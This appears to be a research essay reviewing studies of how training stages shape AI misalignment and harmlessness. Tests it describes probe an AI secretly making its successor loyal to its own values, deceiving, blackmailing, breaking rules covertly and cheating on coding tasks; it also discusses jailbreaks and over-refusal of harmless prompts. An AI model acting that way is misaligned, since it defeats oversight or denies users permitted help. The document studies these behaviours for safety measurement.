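Pretraining text also includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI might deceive people. A model that learns from such text how AIs behave may act the same way when told it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*, and they tested it by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

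Their test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose between making it follow the developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment rate is how often the model picks the bad option. It is closer to a measure of misbehaviour as an agent than of harmlessness as defined at the start, because no user asks for harmful help. However, the model only chooses a letter and doesn't carry out the action.

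The researchers generated millions of documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries, about AI systems in similar situations. In one set the AI always chose the good action, and in the other the bad one. They added one set or the other to the training text, where it made up about 1% of the tokens. In other versions, they added the documents only during midtraining, or only in a final run of one billion tokens. Finally, they gave all the models SFT and DPO based on the OLMo 3 Instruct recipe. These are the misalignment rates on the main set of questions, with no system prompt (a standing instruction) for the finished models:

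| Documents added | When | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| None, and most text about AI removed | – | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Final run | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Badly behaved AI | Midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% |
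| Badly behaved AI | Final run | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that later training weakened but didn't remove. When the researchers added them throughout, the advantage over the ordinary model was 35.5 points before SFT and 21.7 points after DPO. The odds ratio also fell, from 8.0 to 3.5, whereas in the safety pretraining experiment it stayed at about 2.

Surprisingly, when documents about badly behaved AI appeared throughout training, the model ended up better behaved than the ordinary model after SFT and DPO, at 26.9% against 34.9%, but when they appeared only near the end, it stayed worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help later training target it. That would fit the finding that models need some knowledge of harm, but it doesn't explain why late exposure had the opposite effect. Pretraining was also too expensive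 to repeat, so chance could play a part.

### How far to trust these rates

A model that guessed at random would pick the bad option half the time, so the ordinary base model's 44.7% may partly reflect guessing. If so, the added documents could have lowered the rate both by making the model better behaved and by familiarising it with the subject. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to as much as 73.5%, well above chance.

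The documents also closely matched the test, because the researchers wrote them around its questions, with an average of more than 2,800 documents about well-behaved AI per question. The base model's rate still fell from 39.6% to 5.9% on 1,503 textbook questions for which they generated no documents, so it hadn't just memorised the right choices. But these questions had the same format and covered similar dangers. Stories about kind AI characters in other settings had a much weaker effect.

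The effect also survives because the later stages didn't train much on the behaviour being tested. OLMo 3's safety data mostly concern users who ask for harmful content, not AI systems that deceive their developers or seek power. Preference training may leave a trait unchanged when its data are about something else, as with the opinions that Bhatia and colleagues traced. Tice and colleagues blame the same mismatch for the slight rise from 9.2% to 13.2%.

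Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the original rates back either. The researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the misalignment rates stayed roughly where they had been after DPO. In an earlier write-up of the project, some models had returned to their base rates after about 120 million tokens. The revised models used different training data, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the effect of harmless fine-tuning depends heavily on the details, and the collapse after GSM8K is clearly not a general rule.

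### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, an OpenAI team led by Korbak, the first author of the 2023 experiment, tried the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a small commercial reasoning model. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three versions of the model. After ordinary pretraining, one was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so that nothing else would push the models towards good behaviour.

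The three models ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, with the one trained on well-behaved AI at the top. But the differences were smaller than in that study, and all three models chose the good option much more often.

Outside those questions, the models did not rank in the same order. OpenAI ran seven chat tests, including tests of deception, blackmail and compliance with the company's written rules. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI and the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI scored about the same on five tests. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every chat test, both scored at least as well as the model trained without extra documents, so training on documents about AI behaviour may have helped a little whether or not the AI in them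 behaved well.

In the agent tests, the models had chances to break rules secretly or cheat on coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. Averaged over these tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

Reinforcement learning mattered more. Behaviour improved during RLVR on every chat test except blackmail, even though the training tasks were unrelated to safety. OLMo 3.1 Think also got better at handling harmful requests during RLVR. The developers don't know why in either case.

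### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Documents | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the late versions | About 340 million tokens |
| When added | Throughout, in midtraining or in a final run | Between pretraining and SFT |
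| Mixed with other text | Yes | No |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT and RLVR, without safety data |
| How the model answers | Picks an option directly | Reasons first |
| Tests | Multiple choice, including personality questions | The same scenario questions, plus chat and agent tests |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Both studies found an effect in the same direction on the questions they share. The negative results come from chat and agent tests that Tice and colleagues never ran. Their own results also weaken on tests less closely related to the documents. In the base models, documents about well-behaved AI lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality test, but SFT and DPO removed most of the differences between models. Extra documents also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on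 a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

The tests don't show why the effect was smaller on the shared questions. One likely reason is that OpenAI's model had less room to improve. In the earlier study, the finished OLMo 3 7B, which was trained on none of these documents, chose the bad option only 15.2% of the time, the same rate as the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI in its final run. A more capable model with better general training may behave well on these questions without such documents.

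RLVR is another plausible reason, because the earlier study didn't include it. OpenAI reports that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. This doesn't fit Geodesic's toy model, which predicts that a habit that doesn't affect the reward will keep its early lead. But RLVR may not be responsible, since OpenAI's model also reasons before it answers, and thinking through a dilemma may make a model rely less on associations it picked up from the documents.

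The number of documents is a weaker explanation for the difference in effect. OpenAI used about two thirds as many tokens as the late versions in the earlier study. In that study, 500 million tokens in the final run lowered the rate after DPO almost as much as ten times that amount spread over all of training. A larger model might still need more, as the OpenAI researchers note. The insertion point was also similar to that of the final run, so it probably doesn't explain the difference either. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show what would happen if a large model were trained on the documents throughout pretraining.

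Because OpenAI's experiment left out safety training, nothing in the later stages was meant to teach the same behaviour, and the effect should have been easier to see. That makes the negative result more convincing for this set of documents. It is weaker evidence about refusals and rephrased web pages, which OpenAI didn't try.

Some of the remaining explanations would be fairly easy to test. The 6.9-billion-parameter models are public, so someone could train them to reason with RLVR and ask them the same questions before and after. If the gap between the models closed, RLVR would be the likely cause. If not, the size and general ability of OpenAI's model would be the better explanation.

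## Pythia and Llama-7B: how the measure changes which stage gets the credit

The two studies of alignment pretraining disagreed partly because they used different tests. In an older experiment with small models, the choice of test changes which stage seems responsible for harmlessness, even with the same models and training data.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Llama-7B and three models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All the training data came from about 100,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They first used SFT to train the models to reproduce the preferred answers. They then trained each SFT model further with PPO and, separately, with DPO.

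This makes the stages easier to compare than usual. Li and colleagues also used the same learning rate throughout for the two largest models. In their study of opinions, Bhatia and colleagues used a higher learning rate for SFT than for the later stages, which may have inflated SFT's effect.

### Five measures of trustworthiness

Li and colleagues tested the models before SFT, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO. The net changes in the table are relative, and they average over the four models and both kinds of preference training:

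| Measure | The model's task | Net change | Which stage did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue sentences that tend to draw toxic text | Negligible | SFT raised it slightly, preference training lowered it |
| Stereotypes | Say whether it agrees with a prejudiced statement | Agreement up 150% | Mostly SFT |
| Moral recognition | Say whether a wrong action is wrong | Errors down 31% | Both |
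| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer from four or five | Accuracy down 25% | Mostly SFT |
| Privacy | Keep a detail private when asked for it | Leaks up 12% | Mostly preference training |

The stage that seems to make a model worse depends on the measure, with privacy pointing to preference training and truthfulness to SFT. None of the five tests measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. Toxicity is the closest to harmlessness as defined at the start.

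The results on stereotypes and moral recognition may have a common cause. In both tests, the model had to choose between yes and no. Yes was always the prejudiced answer in the stereotype test and always the correct answer in the moral test, where all 983 actions were morally wrong. A model that became more likely to say yes to anything would therefore look both more prejudiced and better at recognizing immoral actions.

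Li and colleagues suggest that the models became more inclined to agree with users, but only to explain the stereotype result. They take the moral result as a sign that models learn morality from Anthropic's data better than they learn the other four traits. Including some innocent actions in the moral test would have shown whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

### Why SFT and preference training moved toxicity in opposite directions

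For the toxicity test, each model wrote five continuations for each of about 1,200 provocative sentence openings. The researchers took the highest Perspective API score among the five and averaged it over the openings.

They explain the result by scoring the training answers with the same classifier. The preferred answers had an average toxicity of 0.13, and 5.7% of them scored above 0.5. The rejected answers averaged 0.18, and 8.6% scored above 0.5. SFT trains only on the preferred answers, so the model also learns to reproduce the toxic ones among them. Preference training uses the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and it reduces toxicity because the rejected ones are more toxic on average.

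The mechanism is plausible, but the changes it explains were probably within the margin of error. We also can't directly compare the answers' average toxicity with the highest toxicity score among five continuations, so we can't tell whether the preferred answers were more toxic than what the base model would have written.

Part of the drop after preference training may come from the way the test works. It takes the highest score among five continuations, which tends to fall when the continuations become more alike, even if the average doesn't. Training made the continuations less varied. Llama-7B's perplexity, which is lower when a model's output is more predictable, fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after SFT and to 5.72 after PPO.

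The small gap between preferred and rejected answers helps explain why preference training did so little. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the single-turn part of Anthropic's data and found that 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. Most of those pairs therefore can't teach a model to avoid harmful answers, because either both answers are safe or only the rejected one is.

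The public data from the Safe RLHF project have the opposite problem. Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. This is possible because the label only means that an answer was the safer of two. SFT on these answers would teach a model to give harmful help, while preference training on the same pairs could still make it less harmful. A comparison on such a dataset would favour preference training, but it would be little evidence of how SFT performs on good answers.

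### Percentage points and odds

Even on the same test, each stage's share of the credit can depend on the scale. Suppose a base model gives unsafe answers to 40% of harmful requests, the SFT model to 4% and the finished model to 1%. Measured in percentage points, SFT accounts for 36 of the 39 points of improvement, or 92%.

Log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) give preference training more credit, as they did in the earlier RLHF calculation:

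| Checkpoint | Unsafe rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 | −0.41 |
| After SFT | 4% | 0.04/0.96 = 0.0417 | −3.18 |
| Finished | 1% | 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101 | −4.60 |

SFT divides the odds by 16 and preference training divides them by about 4.1. SFT's share of the total change in log-odds is therefore

$$\frac{\ln 16}{\ln 16+\ln 4.125}=\frac{2.77}{2.77+1.42}=66\%$$

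SFT still gets most of the credit here, but a somewhat weaker SFT stage would get most of it only in percentage points. If SFT had lowered the rate only to 10%, and preference training had then lowered it to 1%, SFT would get 77% of the credit in percentage points but 43% in log-odds.

Log-odds are also very sensitive to chance when few unsafe answers remain. In a test with 400 prompts, a rate of 1% means four unsafe answers. In the first example, SFT's share in log-odds would be 57% if the finished model had given two unsafe answers and 80% if it had given eight. In percentage points, SFT's share would stay between 91% and 95%.

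### What counts as a base model's answer

The base model's 40% also depends on how its outputs are scored. Text that neither helps nor refuses counts as safe if the judge checks for harmful help, but as a failure if the judge checks for refusals.

Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, the base model helps with 40, refuses 15 and writes something irrelevant for the other 45. Its unsafe rate is 40% if all answers count, but 73% if the irrelevant ones are left out. Leaving them out would raise SFT's share of the reduction in the first example from 92% to 96% when measured in percentage points, and from 66% to 75% when measured in log-odds.

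Published rates for base models vary widely. The ordinary base model in *Beyond Safe Data* had a rate of 9.89%, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. The two papers used different models and requests as well as different scoring.

The prompt can also change the base model's rate without training. The LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot". Readers objected that two of the three models might have picked up refusals from recent training data. Qwen's developers had put instruction data into pretraining for a later version, and Gemma's had filtered out unsafe text. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests,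 though often by saying it didn't understand or didn't know how to help.

In reply, one of the researchers tested Pythia 12B, a larger relative of the models that Li and colleagues used. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when the prompt also described a helpful, detailed and polite assistant. One reader added that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a henchman than from an assistant.

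The 100% doesn't prove that Pythia was harmless, because many of these refusals were also incompetent. The researcher also didn't report how the model answered harmless requests when given the longer prompt, and it may have refused many of those too.

This affects the five measures above because Li and colleagues also gave their base models an assistant prompt. In the toxicity, stereotype and moral tests, the prompt included an instruction to "align with human morals". The starting scores therefore measure how a base model behaves when it predicts the words of a moral assistant. Without that prompt, the starting scores might have been quite different, and so might the changes credited to SFT.

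Research on the models' internal workings also suggests that SFT builds on something already present. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identifies a pattern of activity that controls refusal in chat models. The paper states that base models don't refuse harmful requests, but it finds the same pattern in them when they read such requests. In *base llms refuse too*, strengthening this pattern made base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning seems to have reinforced an existing mechanism in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. The evidence for LLaMA 1 was less clear, and fine-tuning may have changed its refusal mechanism more drastically.

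### When a model refuses more of everything

A rise in refusals of harmful requests can mean that a model has become better at recognising harm or just quicker to refuse. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, the August 2026 study whose refusal-only training made models refuse nearly everything, also trained five models on mixtures of refusals and helpful answers. It tested them on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless ones:

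| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2% / 19.4% | 92.3% / 16.5% | 88.1% / 16.3% |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7% / 28.8% | 90.0% / 14.0% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6% / 10.6% | 92.8% / 22.0% | 96.2% / 31.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.1% / 9.5% | 92.8% / 22.6% | 86.1% / 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.9% / 8.3% | 92.4% / 18.6% | 89.5% / 13.7% |

The study has no directly comparable DPO result for Fanar. The starting models were finished assistants, although the paper calls them "base models", so the table shows the effect of extra SFT.

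SFT raised refusals of harmful prompts in all five models. In Llama and the two Qwens, it also raised refusals of harmless prompts to roughly double or more, so a test with only harmful prompts would overstate how much these models had learned. ALLaM and Fanar clearly improved, refusing more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones.

Signal detection theory gives a way to separate the two effects. Imagine that a model assigns each prompt a danger score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more of everything. Telling harmful and harmless prompts apart better means moving the two groups' scores further apart. If *H* and *B* are the shares of harmful and harmless prompts refused, the distance between the groups is

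$$d'=z(H)-z(B)$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1.) *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same distinction and finds, as its title indicates, that system prompts mainly shift the general tendency to refuse.

For Llama, *d′* rose only from 2.08 to 2.23 during SFT. If *d′* had stayed at 2.08 and the threshold had dropped far enough to produce the new rate of refusals of harmless prompts, the model would have refused 90.4% of harmful prompts. A lower threshold alone would therefore account for about 11 of the 13 points that Llama gained, and about 15 of 22 points for the two Qwen models. These figures are rough because they assume that the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width.

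DPO barely changed *d′* in Qwen 7B (2.33 to 2.35) or Llama (2.23 to 2.26), but it seems to have moved their thresholds in opposite directions. DPO therefore looks harmful for Qwen 7B and beneficial for Llama if we count only refusals of harmful prompts. In ALLaM and Qwen 3B, *d′* fell by about 0.2, so those models became worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The comparison favours SFT somewhat. The researchers tried three to six mixtures of training data for each model. Among the versions that refused at least 90% of the harmful prompts, they picked the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts. They used the same test prompts for this choice and for the final scores.

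A model can refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. In *base llms refuse too*, the base and chat models both refused 3% of harmless requests, but the base model refused 48% of harmful ones and the chat model refused 90%. That raises *d′* from 1.8 to 3.2. The result may depend on how innocent the harmless requests looked.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* shows how much the results of safety training depend on the ordinary examples mixed into the data. After general SFT, the small Portuguese model answered only about 1–3% of harmful requests safely, and a second round of SFT on safety data raised this to 97.2%. In a separate experiment, its developers kept the refusal examples fixed and increased the share of general data in the second round from 10% to 50%. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, but safe answers to harmful requests also fell, from 100% to 87.5%.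 This experiment used only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. All of these changes happened within SFT, so a single safety score for the stage would hide most of them.

### Training that changes only the first words

Two models can refuse the same requests even though training has changed one of them much more deeply. Qi and colleagues compared the Llama 2 and Gemma base models with their chat versions, token by token, on the text of harmful answers. They found evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. Further into the answer, the chat versions predicted much the same text as the base models.

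The researchers also made the base models begin their answers with a short refusal phrase. Depending on the phrase, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. Much of the difference between a base model and an assistant on plain requests can therefore come from learning how to begin an answer.

According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), both SFT and DPO can produce this pattern. Once an answer has started as a refusal, a base model already tends to continue it as one, so it learns less from the later tokens. If the model gives the next token of an example answer the probability *p*, the SFT loss pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, so an unlikely first word gets a much larger push than a word the model already expects.

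This probably isn't the whole explanation. The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that *p* gets close to 1 later in the answer, but they say that a probability of around 0.5 is already high for ordinary language. At 0.5, the push is only about half as strong as at the start.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the data is another cause. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then change to a refusal, so SFT never shows the model how to recover. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so the reward model has little to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise argues that SFT, RLHF and DPO all concentrate learning on the early tokens.

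If SFT teaches the model to open with a refusal, SFT will get most of the credit on a test of plain harmful requests. A later stage that teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer may not raise that score, though it could matter a great deal when a jailbreak gets past the opening refusal.

Newer work suggests that safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models with verifiable safety rewards and repeats the position-by-position comparison. On safety prompts, the trained model's predictions differ strongly from the original's throughout the reasoning and the answer, while on general prompts they differ little. Kumar and colleagues report that DPO also affected more than the first few tokens when they ordered the preference pairs from easy to hard and updated the reference model during training. The depth of the change therefore seems to depend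 more on the data and method than on whether developers call the stage SFT or preference training.

A model may also recognise harm well even if training changed its behaviour only shallowly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signal of harmfulness grows stronger as a harmful answer continues, but shows up clearly only at the special tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits the shallow-alignment hypothesis in selected models and settings, but does not establish that training after pretraining affects only style.

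### When judges disagree

Even the wording of a judge's instructions can change the measured rate of harmful responses. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge model assess six assistants' answers to 400 HarmBench requests, using 12 differently worded instructions with the same definition of harm. Depending on the wording, DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. The largest differences were on copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm.

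Using one judge for every checkpoint doesn't solve the problem, because a change of wording affects some models much more than others. Preference training often changes borderline features of an answer, such as the disclaimer that Zephyr added to its scam message. DPO might appear to have made that message safe under a lenient judge but would show no improvement under a strict one.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges and found that they agreed more about violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the others, marked most of the answers about regulated fields as unsafe. It was also the main judge for the twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints, so a training stage could look worse simply because it made OLMo 3 more willing to give such advice.

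High agreement between judges can be misleading when unsafe answers are rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges agreed on 95.2% of 250 answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.67. Each judge rated about 21 answers unsafe, and they disagreed on 12. If a later stage removes only a few unsafe answers, this much disagreement could hide its effect or make it seem to have one when it doesn't.

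Simpler scoring methods do worse. In the same study, a detector that searched for fixed phrases labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Counting refusals can overstate harm, because an answer that doesn't refuse may still be harmless. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, annotators read 44 answers that didn't effectively refuse harmful prompts, and only 25 of the answers gave harmful help. The rest were confused, partly refused, or redirected the user to something safe.

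Specialised safety classifiers can be biased in favour of SFT on refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a dataset that developers use to train both these classifiers and assistants. All 10,651 of its refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". A classifier trained on these data can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety, whatever follows them. It would then rate harmful answers as safe if they began with an apology, which would overstate the benefit of a training stage that taught a model to apologise before helping.

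Sometimes a judge gives no score. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that Claude refused to score answers to two of six safety prompts, regardless of what the answers said. The average covered only the other four prompts, with no indication that two were missing.

Model judges can still be useful. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that, on a sample of 80 outputs, two model judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But human disagreement also limits how precisely harmlessness can be measured, so small differences between stages may go undetected.

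### Tests that leave nothing to improve

An easy test can hide the benefit of training done after SFT. The finished Llama 2 7B chat model gave no harmful answers to the 330 plain requests that Qi and colleagues used. If an SFT checkpoint had also given none, the test would have shown no benefit from later training, even if that training had made the model much harder to jailbreak.

Scores near the limit also make real gains hard to detect. If a later stage halves the odds of an unsafe answer, a 4% rate falls to about 2%, and a test would need around 1,100 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A 40% rate would fall to about 25%, and around 140 prompts per model would be enough. (Both figures assume separate prompts for each model. Using the same prompts usually reduces the number needed.) The OLMo 3 checkpoint tests used 436 SORRY-Bench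 prompts, so they could easily have missed a halving of the odds at a later stage.

Harder prompts solve this only if they resemble what the developer cares about. Zhang found no harmful answers in HarmBench's harassment category, however the judge's instructions were worded, so those 25 prompts can't distinguish between the models. Replacing them with obscure jailbreaks would measure resistance to jailbreaks instead of harassment.

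### A fair comparison of training stages

Repeating the training matters as well, because two runs can differ by chance. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned the same models on the same data with three random seeds. The resulting rates of compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A fair comparison would therefore need at least the following:

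1. **Training:** Start from one base model and train all four combinations of SFT and preference training, with and without safety data. Build both kinds of safety data from the same prompts and equally good answers, and run each combination with at least three seeds.
2. **Base model:** Test it with a plain prompt and with an assistant prompt. Count harmful help, refusals and irrelevant text separately.
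3. **Prompts:** Pair harmful requests with similar harmless ones, and report refusals of both. Include jailbreaks and long conversations, with enough prompts to detect a halving of the odds at the safest checkpoint.
4. **Judges:** Use at least two judges with several wordings each, report the answers they decline to score, and have people check a sample. Don't use a reward model from training as a judge.
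5. **Results:** Give each stage's effect in percentage points and in log-odds, with margins of error that cover both the prompts and the seeds. Test the finished models again after some harmless fine-tuning, since a gain may not survive it.
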